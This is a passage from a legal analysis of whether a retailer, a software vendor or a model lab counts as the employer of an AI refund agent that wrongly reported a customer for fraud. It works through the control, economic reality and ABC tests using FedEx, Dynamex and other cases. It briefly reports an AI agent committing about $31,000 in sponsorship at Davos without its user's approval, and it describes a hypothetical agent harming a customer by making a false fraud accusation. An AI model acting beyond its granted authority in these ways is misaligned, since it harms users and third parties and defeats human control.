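| Instructions | The retailer instructs the AI agent but cannot direct the vendor's staff or rewrite its code | Contracting |
| Own occupation or business | The vendor sells access to its software for a living | Contracting |
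| Usual supervision | Software companies normally work without a customer supervising them | Contracting |
| Skill | Building an AI agent takes specialists | Contracting |
| Tools and place | The vendor supplies the system; the retailer supplies records and accounts | Mostly contracting |
| Length of the relationship | An ongoing service | Employment, weakly |
| Payment | A fee for each case | Contracting |
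| Regular business | Handling refunds is part of running a store | Employment |
| Beliefs | Both companies think of the vendor as a supplier | Contracting, weakly |
| Hirer in business | The retailer is a business | Employment, weakly |
| Power to dismiss | The retailer can stop using the service | Either |

The vendor is almost certainly an independent contractor, because the retailer's instructions do not cover most of the vendor's work, such as choosing the model, testing the system and deciding when to update it. The best counterargument is that the instructions do direct part of the service itself. The answer might change if the vendor had only one customer and that customer's engineers ran its daily work.

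The vendor could still be a legal agent without being an employee, which would help the customer because the fraud report went out in the retailer's name. But *Agent and Principal*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, defines every legal agent as someone subject to control over the "manner and means" of the work, which is how § 7.07 defines an employee. A jury that followed the instruction literally might decide that the vendor was neither an agent nor an employee.

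FedEx said in 2014 that since 2011 its ground delivery business had contracted only with incorporated businesses that treated the drivers as their own employees. A retailer that buys an AI agent from a vendor similarly has a company between itself and the agent. Someone hit by a careless delivery driver can usually recover from the small company that employs the driver, but the refund customer cannot rely on the same rule against the vendor unless a court is willing to treat the vendor as the AI agent's employer.

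### Control over steps that nobody chose

The retailer seems to have complete control over the AI agent. It can rewrite the instructions between cases, remove the agent's power to report fraud, or shut the agent down mid-case. The agent cannot quit or negotiate for more discretion. But nobody at the retailer decided which records the agent would open in the customer's case or what it would infer from them. The retailer left those choices to the agent, just as a store owner who asks an electrician for working lights leaves the method to the electrician.

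In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives most weight to the fact that no human chooses the AI agent's steps. When a user sets a goal and the AI agent plans how to reach it, Yao argues, the user controls the "what" and the AI agent controls the "how". The user is then in the same position as a contractor's client, who generally does not answer for the contractor's methods. In Yao's view, if the AI agent's methods turn out to be wrongful or financially binding, liability should fall on the "developer or deployer" that gave the AI agent so much room to act, rather than automatically on the user.

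Yao's main example comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

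Yao would have a court search the log of the AI agent's actions for a goal that a person set, then for an ordinary chain of means and ends from that goal to the harmful step. Sponsorship is a way of getting into Davos, so the comparison with a contractor holds even though Heyneman never approved the payment. The court would also check the AI agent's permissions and whether it should have asked for confirmation before a step that was irreversible, committed money or affected outsiders. If the AI agent had adopted an aim of its own, Yao would instead turn to the rules on workers who depart from their jobs.

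This seems right for Heyneman, who gave a short request to somebody else's product. But Yao also wants to hold the developer liable, and the contractor rule is only a reason not to hold the client liable for the contractor's wrongs. It leaves the injured person with a claim against the contractor, which here is software. To reach the developer, Yao compares the developer to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools and failed to restrict their use. Liability on that basis depends on the developer's own carelessness or a defective product, which must be proved separately. Yao partly accepts this by proposing a standard of care for developers, which would include asking the user before any high-risk action.

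The mapping is also hard to apply to the refund agent because the retailer is both the user that set the goal and the deployer that decided what the agent could do. Moving liability from user to deployer therefore leaves it with the retailer. Yao would hold the retailer less responsible if it had neither controlled nor knowingly approved the means, but the retailer gave the agent authority to report people for fraud in its name. Yao accepts that users who knowingly grant broad authority may share the blame.

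The larger difficulty is that Yao looks mainly at what the user specified, while under the control test a court looks at what the hirer had the right to specify. FedEx's agreement stated that the manner and means were up to the driver and that nobody at FedEx could prescribe the route. The Ninth Circuit still found that the drivers were employees, because of the other powers FedEx kept. The retailer has given up even less than FedEx, since it signed no agreement leaving the methods to the AI agent, and the agent could not enforce one. On this view, keeping the right to direct the agent is enough to make a deployer resemble an employer, even if it chooses to let the agent run unattended.

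However, the power to give orders and end the arrangement cannot be enough to show employment. Under § 8.09 of the newer Restatement, every legal agent must obey the hirer's lawful instructions, including legal agents who are independent contractors. Anyone who uses an AI agent can also type a new instruction or close the program, so the reserved-power view, taken to its limit, would make every user an employer. The hirer must also have a right to control the manner and means of the work, and this varies a good deal from one AI agent to another. One product may let the deployer prescribe checks, see the plan and hold certain actions for approval, while another may offer only a text box and a stop button.

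According to the Arizona case *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), courts in borrowed-employee cases typically examine whether the lender controlled, or kept a right to control, the acts that led to the injury. A court could examine the retailer's power over fraud reports in the same way. The retailer could have switched the reports off, required an employee to approve each one, or told the AI agent what evidence it needed. Each of these powers is control over the means of handling a case, even if the retailer never used it. Heyneman's position depends on whether his product let him set a spending limit or require approval before it made a commitment.

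Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to treating software as a human worker. They would use agency law to identify harms and engineering to avoid them. One important engineering tool is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent can send a fraud report through an API only if the receiving system accepts it. This is an argument against applying the control test directly, but it also makes the test easier to use by analogy, because a court trying to find out who could control the means can examine permissions, settings and access records without needing to know how the model reasons.

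On that evidence, the retailer looks more like an employer than a contractor's client. The case for treating a consumer as an employer is weaker if the consumer cannot inspect or change the agent's method, and Yao's comparison is more persuasive there. The number of cases the AI agent handles alone should not change the answer, since otherwise a deployer could avoid the employer's role by not supervising the agent.

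### Different answers for the same drivers

Courts have had trouble applying the control test consistently even to people. FedEx drivers illustrate this well because they worked under similar agreements across the country. After drivers sued in about forty states, a federal trial court in Indiana heard the cases together. It held that the drivers were contractors in every state that used common-law agency principles to decide the question. The court treated the drivers' ability to own several routes and profit from them as decisive.

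The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision for California in 2014. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Cir. Says FedEx Drivers in Two States Are Employees* (2014) reported a companion ruling on claims by another 363 drivers. A few weeks later, the Kansas Supreme Court held in *Craig v. FedEx Ground Package System, Inc* (2014) that 479 Kansas drivers were employees too.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion. In *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2009), the majority held that drivers in Wilmington, Massachusetts, were contractors and had no right to bargain as a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union bargaining, later classed drivers in Hartford, Connecticut, as employees while admitting that the facts were "virtually identical". In *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2017), Judge Millett wrote, "Both cannot be right," and the court held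 that the Hartford drivers were also contractors.

The judges mostly disagreed about how to weigh the facts. The D.C. Circuit considered the factors in terms of the drivers' "entrepreneurial opportunity", meaning their chance to gain or lose money as a business would. The Ninth Circuit gave most weight to control and found no sign that California had adopted the D.C. Circuit's approach. Before the Kansas ruling, another federal appeals court had said it was "unsure" what principle should guide the weighing in a close case.

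The Kansas Supreme Court used a list of twenty factors, after revising an older version that listed the rights to "discharge" and to "terminate" a worker separately. It called the dispute "a close case by design, not happenstance", since FedEx's lawyer had acknowledged that the company structured its agreements so that it could call the drivers contractors and avoid the costs of employees.

The split over entrepreneurial opportunity would probably matter less for AI agents than for drivers. A driver can buy a second van and hire someone to drive it, so a court that emphasizes business opportunity may reach a different answer from one that emphasizes control. The refund agent cannot profit from anything, but the vendor can. Both approaches therefore make the vendor a contractor, and neither treats the AI agent as having a business of its own. Unused control is the harder issue for AI agents,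 and the courier cases of 1991 and 2006 suggest that judges could easily disagree about it too.

In *Gig-Dependence*, Cunningham-Parmeter (2019) argues that the more popular tests have given "indeterminate results" for people who find work through apps, and prefers the ABC test. Torrey summarizes part of the argument in *The Misclassification Debate Surrounding Platform-Based Gig Workers*. The control test suits injury claims but not the worker-protection laws that later copied it, which were meant to widen a business's responsibilities. A worker can need those laws' protection even when nobody supervises the work, so Cunningham-Parmeter would ask about economic autonomy instead.

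This objection to copying the test does not apply to the refund customer. She is an outsider who has suffered a loss, like the people in the original cases, and her claim does not concern whether the AI agent should receive overtime. The complaint about indeterminate results does apply, because a court deciding her case would have the same list of factors and no agreed way to weigh them.

The FedEx rulings are also an imperfect guide to her case because they concerned wages, expenses and union rights. Reyes (2023) points out that courts regularly treat decisions about employment statutes as if they settled claims under respondeat superior, and vice versa, because both use the word "employee". The Kansas judges, for instance, cited unemployment tax, workers' compensation and injury cases for the same test. Reyes objects that the word means very different things in the two settings. The FedEx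 cases are therefore better evidence of how judges reason about control than of who should compensate a stranger.

### The English comparison

English courts give control less weight. Under the Barclays case, the inquiry ends if the wrongdoer clearly ran an independent business. In doubtful cases, a judge can use Lord Phillips's five reasons to help decide whether the relationship was akin to employment. In a 2023 case about an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation, Lord Burrows listed features that may matter to that question, including payment, control, how integral the work is to the organization, whether it benefits the organization, and how appointment and termination work.

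The vendor would still be a contractor in England, because it runs its own business. The refund agent resembles an employee more under the English approach than under the American one. Its work is an integral part of the retailer's business and benefits the retailer, and the retailer decides when the agent starts and stops. It would matter less that nobody chose the agent's steps, because English judges accept that many employers cannot tell skilled employees how to do their jobs.

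Two formal obstacles in American law, the lack of pay and the lack of agreement, also matter less in UK law. The UK Supreme Court held that the unpaid elder's relationship with the congregation was akin to employment, although the claim failed for another reason. In the prison kitchen case, the prisoner had no employment contract and had to work. Lord Reed thought that this compulsion strengthened the case for making the prison service liable. Under the American definition, by contrast, a legal agent has to agree to act for the hirer.

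But the elder and the prisoner were both people who could commit a legal wrong, which software cannot do under present law. Even if an English judge found that the refund agent's position was very like a clerk's, there would be no wrong by the agent for the retailer to answer for.

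## Applying the economic reality test to an AI agent and its supplier

Judges use the economic reality test mainly in wage claims, to decide whether a worker depends on the hirer or runs their own business. The test would not by itself determine who must compensate the refund customer. But judges applying it consider profit and business risk, which are among the better reasons for making a hirer pay for a worker's wrongs, so it is worth trying on an AI agent.

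### The Supreme Court cases of the 1940s

The U.S. Supreme Court developed the test between 1944 and 1947 in cases under three New Deal laws. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed this history in its February 2026 proposal for the new federal rule. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), the Court held that "employee" in the law on union bargaining covered more people than it did at common law. In *United States v. Silk* (1947), a Social Security case, it listed five important factors: control, opportunities for profit or loss, investment in facilities, the permanence of the relationship, and skill. Men who unloaded coal were employees because they could gain or lose only through the work of their hands and their simple tools. Truck drivers in the same case were contractors because they owned their trucks, hired their own helpers and could profit from good management.

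On the day it decided *Silk*, the Court also held that meat boners at a slaughterhouse were employees under the Fair Labor Standards Act. They earned more if they worked efficiently, but the Court thought this was closer to piecework than to running a business. A week later, it held that a dance hall was not a band leader's employer even though their contract gave the hall the right to control the band. Under the control test, such a clause would be strong evidence of employment.

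Congress soon brought back the common-law test for union bargaining and Social Security. It made no such change to the Fair Labor Standards Act, so the economic reality test still applied there. From the 1970s, federal appeals courts turned the Supreme Court's remarks into lists of factors, usually six.

### The rule of November 2026

The Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule with two "core" factors. One is what kind of control the hirer has over the work and how much, and the other is whether the worker can make or lose money through their own initiative or investment. The investment writer Gayed (2026) reports in *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back* that if both factors point to the same classification, there is a "substantial likelihood" that it is correct. Three further factors help when the core factors point to different classifications.

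The table follows the February proposal, which the Department modified somewhat before making it final.

| Factor | Evidence of employment | Evidence of a separate business |
|---|---|---|
| Control (core) | The hirer sets the schedule or workload, or stops the worker from working for others | The worker sets the schedule, chooses projects or can work for the hirer's competitors |
| Profit or loss (core) | The worker cannot affect their earnings except by working longer or faster | The worker can gain or lose through initiative or by managing an investment |
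| Skill | The work needs no special training, or the hirer provides it | The worker brings specialized skill |
| Permanence | The relationship is continuous or has no set end | The work is sporadic or for a fixed period |
| Integrated unit of production | The work is one component of the hirer's production process | The work can be separated from that process |

Under the last factor, work can be necessary to a business without being part of its integrated unit. In one of the proposal's examples, a part-time newspaper editor who works from home, assigning articles and laying out pages together with staff editors, is part of the unit. A freelance journalist who submits an article every two or three weeks is not.

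In another example, a truck owner hauls goods for a logistics company. The company requires drug and alcohol tests because federal law does, and her contract penalizes missed deadlines. Neither counts as control. *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the final rule takes the same position on testing, safety standards and agreed deadlines, but that further restrictions on how drivers do their work may count as control.

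The Department also gives more weight to what the parties do than to what their contract allows. In the February wording, a business's authority to supervise or discipline a worker "may be of little relevance" if the business never uses it. This is nearly the opposite of the control test, under which FedEx's unused powers counted against it.

### How often the rule has changed

The new rule is the Department of Labor's third in six years. *Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2021), published that January, introduced the two core factors. After a change of administration, the Department delayed the 2021 rule four days before it was due to take effect, then withdrew it in May. In 2022 a federal court in Texas threw out the delay and the withdrawal and concluded that the rule had been in force all along.

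The Department of Labor (2024) then replaced it with six factors that had no fixed weight. Investment became a separate factor again, and the Department again asked whether the work was an important part of the hirer's business. It also allowed a hirer's right to control the work to count as control even if the hirer never used it. In May 2025, under another administration, the Department stopped applying this rule in its own investigations.

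The Department has reversed even its advice on single cases. In a 2019 opinion letter, it said that people who found customers through an online marketplace were not the marketplace's employees, because in reality they worked for the customers. It withdrew the letter in February 2021 and reissued it in May 2025.

*Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) compares the repeated rule changes to a "ping-pong match". Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling expects the latest version to give workers and employers greater clarity, according to *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* (Golden, 2026). Gayed reports that the Department estimates businesses will spend $488.2 million learning the new test and that clarity will then save $682.7 million a year. The rule presumably has to last longer than the previous two to produce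 those savings.

Opponents filed five lawsuits against the 2024 rule, and courts paused those still pending while the Department wrote a replacement. Gibson Dunn's *US Department of Labor Initiates Rulemaking to Readopt Its 2021 Interpretation* noted that the replacement could face challenges too, but nobody appears to have reported one by early December 2026.

The question has changed much less than the rules. Since 1947, judges and officials have asked whether the worker depends on someone else's business or has their own, and they have looked at much the same facts. The rules are only the Department's interpretation of the Act. Judges have their own precedents, which don't always produce consistent results either. In 1984, one federal appeals court held that people picking cucumbers for pickles were not employees, and three years later another used the same six factors to hold that such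 workers were employees.

The change about unused powers is probably the most important one for AI agents. The retailer could require a person to approve each fraud report but doesn't. Under the 2024 rule, that unused power could count as control, but from January 22, 2027, the Department will give it little weight. A retailer planning how to supervise an AI agent over the next five years could not safely rely on either position.

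### The refund agent as the worker

An employee under the Fair Labor Standards Act must be an "individual". This excludes software and, read literally, a vendor that is a company, so the economic reality test can apply to either only by analogy.

If the refund agent is the worker, the control factor favors employment. The retailer decides which cases the agent gets and writes the instructions it follows in all of them. The retailer is actually exercising control, even if nobody watches individual cases. Some instructions would not count as control, such as telling the agent to follow privacy law or to meet an agreed accuracy standard. It makes sense to keep this exception for AI agents, since a deployer should not become an employer just by insisting on safety.

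The vendor may be running the same software for hundreds of other stores at once, some of them the retailer's competitors. A person with that many customers would look like a contractor, but the software has no business of its own. The vendor chose those customers and collects their fees, so they are evidence about the vendor's business.

The agent has no earnings, so it cannot affect its own profit or loss. Read literally, this factor also favors employment, so both core factors agree and there is a "substantial likelihood" that the agent is an employee. The other factors favor employment too. Refund work needs little special training, the arrangement has no set end, and the agent works inside the retailer's own refund process, more like the newspaper editor than the freelance journalist.

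A cash register would get the same result, so the result is less clear than it looks. The store decides when to use the register and keeps it indefinitely as part of the checkout process. The register earns no money, and no other business uses it. Appeals courts have warned against applying the factors mechanically because the factors are meant to help a judge estimate how far a worker depends on the hirer. A cash register does not depend on anyone for work in the relevant sense.

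The refund agent does not depend on the retailer in the sense the test requires, because software doesn't need work. The meat boners needed the slaughterhouse because they had to earn a living, and that need is why the Act protected them. The refund agent handles only the refunds the retailer sends it, but it has no rent to pay and loses nothing if the retailer cancels the service. Under the Department's proposal, dependence means needing a hirer for work, as a typical employee does, regardless of how much the worker earns or whether they have other income.

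### The vendor as the worker

The test works much better on the vendor. Suppose the vendor charges 50 cents a case, or $5,000 a month for the retailer's 10,000 cases, and pays the lab 10 cents of that to use its model. If the lab doubles its price, the vendor earns $1,000 less a month. If the vendor's engineers halve how much each case uses the model, it earns $500 more. The vendor therefore has an opportunity for profit or loss in the Department's sense. It also chooses its customers and sets its own schedule, and the retailer's deadlines and accuracy targets are normal terms between businesses.

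Both core factors therefore indicate that the vendor is a contractor. The open-ended contract and the agent's place in the refund process are some evidence for employment. But under the proposal, when the two core factors agree, the lesser factors are "highly unlikely" to outweigh them.

A two-person vendor selling to a national chain can also be a business, however much more the chain has invested. In one of the Department's examples, a home-repair worker finds jobs through an app on which the company has spent millions of dollars. The worker still has an opportunity for profit because he can raise his earnings through his own initiative and equipment.

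The answer could change for a single programmer who works full time maintaining the refund agent, is paid by the hour, and does tasks the retailer assigns. She would probably be an employee even if she also sold a successful app of her own. The Department gives the example of a construction worker who is part owner of a profitable food truck. The truck is a separate business, so it doesn't affect whether the worker depends on the construction company for building work.

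Depending on the lab does not make the vendor its employee, even if the vendor might have nothing to sell without the lab's model, because the vendor pays the lab and does no work for it. A restaurant can likewise depend on its only fish supplier without becoming the supplier's employee.

### Gain and risk without a livelihood

A court can usefully ask whose business the refund agent is in, but not whether the agent is in business for itself. The first question is about which company gains when the agent does well and loses when it does badly, and the judges in *Silk* asked something similar about the truck drivers. On Lord Reed's reasoning, whoever runs a business for profit should also bear the risks it creates.

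In the refund example, the retailer stands to gain or lose the most. Human clerks who took six minutes a case at $20 an hour would cost $20,000 a month, so the retailer saves $15,000 by paying the vendor $5,000 instead. It also loses less to fraud if the agent catches more of it, and loses sales if the agent drives honest customers away. The vendor gets its 50 cents whether the fraud report is right or wrong, although it may lose the contract if the agent makes too many mistakes.

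None of these companies bears the $40,000 loss unless a court makes it pay. The retailer's savings would then look smaller, as they should if harm to wrongly accused customers is part of the cost of using the agent.

But benefit cannot be the whole test, because anyone who hires a contractor expects to benefit. Barclays benefited from the doctor's medical examinations and was still not liable for his assaults. If benefit were enough, the payment network might have to pay too, since it benefits from reports of real fraud. A workable version of the test must also distinguish the company running the activity from everyone else who benefits.

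### Diamantis's employed algorithm

In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes combining benefit with control. A corporation can act only through people, and the law treats its employees' conduct as the corporation's because the corporation controls them, benefits from their work, and is in the best position to correct them. Diamantis argues that the same reasons apply to a corporation's algorithms, so the law should treat what they do as the corporation's conduct too.

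One case behind this argument is the death of Wanda Holbrook, who worked at a car plant. In 2015 an assembly robot there bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area where it should not have been, and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply allege that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier careless act by a company that had led to her death. The refund customer has the same problem if everyone at the retailer and the vendor was reasonably careful.

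*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) says a corporation employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. If the algorithm then causes civil or criminal harm, the corporation is liable as if a human employee had caused it. The algorithm doesn't become a legal person. The definition keeps control and benefit, the two facts about employment that matter most for liability, and drops wages and livelihood, which matter for worker protection.

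Diamantis also argues that some corporations have noticed that liability rules written for human staff apply badly to software, and are automating quickly to reduce their legal risk. Given the retailer's $15,000 a month, the motive may simply be to save money. Whatever the motive, companies have an incentive to automate, because replacing a clerk with software lowers the wage bill and may also remove a source of liability.

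The retailer meets the definition of an employer fairly easily because it writes the instructions, can turn fraud reports off, and gets most of the savings. But this is a proposal for changing the law, and like Lior's comparison with a legal agent, it needs a standard for deciding when software has done wrong. For wrongs that require intent or knowledge, Diamantis proposed in 2020 that courts infer the mental state from a pattern of harmful conduct. That might work if the agent had wrongly reported hundreds of customers for the same reason, but it would not help much with a single report.

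In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady objects to comparing AI with an employee at all. Respondeat superior can make a company answer for a rogue employee whose conduct departs from what the company designed. Brady argues that an AI system cannot go rogue in that way, because it carries out instructions and pursues goals that the company gave it, and that it does not intend to benefit anyone. Brady would treat AI as part of the company, so that the AI's conduct and the information it holds count toward what the company did and knew.

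This is persuasive for a system that a company builds and trains for its own use, the kind Brady mainly has in mind. It fits the refund agent less well, because the retailer did not design the model and could not have predicted every inference the agent would draw from a delivery record. The practical difference is also small, because Brady and Diamantis would both hold the company responsible, and Diamantis, in the 2021 version of his argument, already treats an algorithm's conduct as the company's own.

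### Measuring "substantial" when three companies benefit

Deciding who employs the refund agent is harder because the lab, the vendor and the retailer all have some control over it and make money from it. One, two or all three could be its employer, depending on what counts as "substantial".

Benefit can at least be measured, and in more than one way. Of the $20,000 a month that clerks would have cost, the retailer keeps 75 percent, the vendor gets 20 percent before its other costs, and the lab gets 5 percent. By share, the lab's benefit hardly looks substantial. But if the lab earns the same $1,000 a month from each of 5,000 such deployments, it takes in $5 million a month, far more than this retailer saves. A third measure compares the benefit with each company's total income. By that measure, $15,000 could be trivial for a national chain, while $4,000 could be most of what a new vendor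 earns.

A company's share of the gain from the particular deployment seems the best measure. Comparing that gain with the company's total income would let the largest companies escape responsibility most easily, because a single deployment brings in only a small part of what they earn. Adding up a lab's income from all its customers would make the lab an employer of nearly everything built on its model, including AI agents it doesn't know about.

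A court could narrow the control factor in a similar way by asking who had power over the act that caused the harm, as courts do in the borrowed-employee cases. The retailer clearly had that power. The vendor could have left fraud reports out of the product or required certain evidence before the agent could send one. The lab could have trained its model to be more cautious about accusing people, but it had no control over whether this agent could contact the payment network.

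Under this test, the retailer employs the agent, the vendor probably does too, and the lab probably doesn't. The English court that held two firms liable for the flooded factory accepted that a human worker can have two employers, and the customer could then recover from either company. The vendor's status remains doubtful because nobody can say whether 20 percent of the gain is substantial until a court sets a threshold or decides a few cases. Courts have already had trouble deciding how much control makes a company an employer, and a test that requires both control and benefit would give them a second question of degree to settle.

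The lab's control and earnings depend on how it supplies the model. A lab that hosts the model and can monitor or block requests has continuing control. A lab that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot take them back and may earn nothing from their use. If the lab sold the refund agent directly, it would also be the vendor, so it would have the vendor's control and receive both companies' shares of the money.

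Because Diamantis requires both control and benefit, a company can avoid responsibility by giving up either one. It is unlikely to give up the benefit, so it has a reason to give up control, for example by buying a sealed product with no settings. This matters less if the vendor keeps the control that the retailer gives up and takes a large enough share of the gain, because the customer can then recover from the vendor. It matters more if the retailer downloads a model, connects it to its refund system and leaves it alone. No other company then has control, and a court should treat the retailer's decision to let the agent run unattended as an exercise of control. Under the Department's preference for actual practice, the retailer could argue that it had exercised none.

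## Applying the ABC test to an AI agent and its supplier

The ABC test presumes employment and makes the hirer disprove it, which avoids much of the weighing of facts that the control and economic reality tests require. But courts and legislators adopted it for workers' own claims, so it is less clear that it can help someone a worker has harmed, such as the refund customer.

### The three parts

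In *Dynamex*, the California Supreme Court held that a hirer must prove all of the following:

- Part A: The worker is free from the hirer's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- Part B: The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- Part C: The worker customarily runs an independently established trade, occupation or business of the same kind as the work.

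If the hirer fails any part, the worker is an employee. A judge can take the parts in any order, but the court suggested that starting with B or C will often be best because they can be easier to decide than control.

A hirer can fail part A even if it leaves people alone while they work. In a 2007 Vermont case, a children's clothing company sent yarn and patterns to people who knitted at home on their own machines, whenever they liked. The company could not show that the knitters were free from its control, because the patterns determined what they knitted and how.

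Part B distinguishes a plumber who fixes a leak in a store's bathroom from a decorator who regularly works on a bakery's custom cakes, because plumbing is not part of the store's business but cake decorating is part of the bakery's.

Part C requires the worker to actually have a business, and permission to work for other customers is not enough. In a 1998 Virginia case, a construction company failed this part even though its siding installers brought their own tools, because it could not show that they had business cards, licenses, phones or premises, or any income from anyone else.

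The presumption applies even if the company denies hiring the worker. *Mejia v. Roussos Constr., Inc.* (2022), a case note by the law firm Proskauer, describes a trial in which the judge told the jury to decide first whether a construction company had hired the workers. The jury found for the company. The California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment because the presumption applied without the workers having to prove that the company had hired them.

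### Why California adopted the test

Dynamex treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it converted all of them to contractors to save money. The drivers said they did essentially the same work as before. But they now had to pay for their own vehicles, fuel, tolls and insurance. The California Supreme Court worried that companies that cut costs by relabeling their workers would take business from competitors who obeyed the wage laws.

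Companies had used contracts in this way long before. Dagan and Fisk, in *Independent Contractors and the ABCs of Contract Law*, describe early twentieth-century employers who fired their delivery drivers, sold them the trucks, and then contracted with them as peddlers of ice or baked goods. This saved the companies payroll taxes and freed them from having to compensate people the drivers injured.

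Businesses object that the ABC test overrides terms that both sides freely chose. Dagan and Fisk, who trace the test to Maine in 1935, reply that contract law based on respect for both parties would never have let a hirer use its contracts to escape minimum standards.

*Dynamex* applied the ABC test only to the wage orders. Assembly Bill 5, which the governor signed in September 2019, extended the test to the rest of the Labor Code and to the Unemployment Insurance Code, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*.

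### Whether the test covers injuries to strangers

California's current statute, *Labor Code section 2775*, applies the ABC test only to the Labor Code, the Unemployment Insurance Code and the wage orders. Workers' compensation is part of the Labor Code, so the test can help a courier who is hurt in a crash while working, but not the driver of the other car, whose claim comes from ordinary negligence law.

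Two crash victims tried to use the ABC test in the California Court of Appeal's *Josefina Alcazar v. IDEXX Laboratories, Inc* (2020). In June 2017, a driver for a separate courier company hit their car on a freeway on his way to a laboratory owned by IDEXX, which tests samples for vets. IDEXX designed the couriers' routes, could see in real time when they reached each stop, and set standards for handling the samples. The court refused to apply the ABC test to an injury claim and used the older *Borello* test, under which the right to control the work matters most. It held that IDEXX was merely monitoring its contract with the courier company. IDEXX did not pay the courier and could not dismiss him, so it was not his employer and did not have to compensate the victims.

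The court relied on a 2018 case about a taxi driver. According to the law firm AALRR, the judges in that case applied the ABC test to the driver's wage-order claims and *Borello* to the rest. The IDEXX opinion is weak authority because it is unpublished, so lawyers generally cannot cite it as precedent. It also does not mention Assembly Bill 5, which had taken effect about seven weeks earlier. But the statute's wording leads to the same answer.

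*Depianti v. Jan-Pro Franchising Int'l, Inc* (2013) is stronger authority. In that case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court used both tests in one opinion. Giovani Depianti, a cleaner, bought a franchise from a regional company that had bought its rights from Jan-Pro. He claimed that Jan-Pro was liable for the regional company's misleading statements and had misclassified him as a contractor.

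The court applied a version of the control test to the misleading statements, which raised a question of vicarious liability. Under that test, a company like Jan-Pro is liable only if it controlled, or had a right to control, the specific policy or practice that caused the harm. The court applied the state's ABC statute to the misclassification claim and held that Jan-Pro could be liable even though it had no contract with Depianti. If a contract were required, a company could make an "end run" around the wage laws by putting another company between itself and its workers.

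The California and Massachusetts courts therefore agree, and the refund customer could not rely on the ABC test in either state. A legislature could still adopt parts of the test for AI agents, but the case for doing so depends on which of the reasons behind it also apply to them. One important reason, that workers need wages and have little bargaining power, has nothing to do with a stranger's $40,000 loss. The concern about evasion is more relevant, because the companies that sold their trucks to their drivers were avoiding injury claims as well as taxes.

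### The refund agent as the worker

The California statute covers a "person" who works for pay, so it excludes the AI agent. If a court applied the test by analogy, the retailer would have to prove that its software meets all three parts.

Part A raises the same problem as the control test but moves the burden of proof from the customer to the retailer. The customer would not have to persuade a court that the retailer's unused powers amounted to control. Instead, the retailer would have to prove that the agent was free from its control, and any remaining doubt would count against it. The retailer would probably fail, because the agent's instructions are a lot like the Vermont company's knitting patterns, and it would not matter that nobody at the retailer was watching when the agent sent the fraud report.

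The answer under part B is clearer because stores handle refunds every day. The retailer might argue that it sells goods and leaves refunds to a specialist. A timber company made a similar argument in Maine in 1998, saying that cutting trees was not its business because it owned no harvesting equipment. The court disagreed because the company bought standing trees and sold the cut timber, so cutting was an integral part of its business. Likewise, a retailer that no longer has any refund clerks is still in the business of selling goods and taking some of them back.

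Reporting suspected fraud is a little further from selling goods, but the retailer does it regularly as part of deciding refunds. The retailer would fail part B for the reports too, unless they were so rare that a court could call them incidental.

Every AI agent would fail part C because software has no trade of its own. A hirer has to prove all three parts, so no deployer could rebut the presumption. Any version of the test for AI agents would have to drop part C or apply it to the company that supplies the agent.

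### The vendor as the worker

Most vendors satisfy part C easily because they are incorporated, advertise, and have other customers. A new vendor with only one customer is a harder case. Connecticut's highest court held in 2017 that a lack of other customers was not enough by itself to make some auto repair appraisers fail part C. The appraisers had their own licenses, offices and business cards and were looking for more work. A vendor that the retailer had set up to serve only the retailer would probably fail.

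The retailer could probably also prove part A, since it has little control over the vendor's work. But it would fail part B, because the vendor has taken over refunds, which are part of the retailer's usual business. Failing one part is enough to make the vendor an employee, so a software company with hundreds of customers would count as the retailer's employee.

The retailer could answer that the vendor supplies software and the retailer does not. The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Weiss v. Loomis, Sayles & Co., Inc* (2020) shows why that answer might fail. Joel Weiss, a software engineer, worked for three years at an investment firm, hired through a staffing company and his own two-person corporation. The firm gave him a desk, a computer and an email address, and ended the arrangement without explanation. He then claimed he had been an employee. The trial judge ruled for the firm partway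 through the trial.

The appeals court ordered a new trial because a jury could have found for Weiss on all three parts. The firm's business was managing money, but it ran a technology group of 40 employees and 80 to 100 contractors, with a budget of about $50 million, and on its website it described the group's work as important to its success. The court explained that a service can be part of a company's usual business without being its main product. Whether the service is necessary or merely incidental matters, and so does how the company describes itself.

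Unlike Weiss, a person whom the firm had asked for by name, the refund vendor is a real company selling a product. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, explains that the ABC test does not apply to a genuine contract between two businesses if the hirer can prove that a list of conditions is met, including that the supplier is free from the hirer's control. The *Borello* test then determines the supplier's status. According to UC San Diego, this exemption at first covered only corporations and limited liability companies, and the legislature later extended it to partnerships and sole proprietors. The refund vendor would probably qualify and then count as a contractor.

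A customer who treated the vendor as the AI agent's employer and the retailer as a second employer would also have trouble using the ABC test. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), both the California Court of Appeal and the Ninth Circuit have refused to use the test to decide whether a worker has a second employer. The retailer would then be in the same position as IDEXX, with a supplier between itself and the worker. But the retailer has more control than IDEXX did, because its instructions go straight to the AI agent and apply in every case. IDEXX sent pickup details to the courier company, which gave the couriers their assignments.

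### Presuming that the deployer answers

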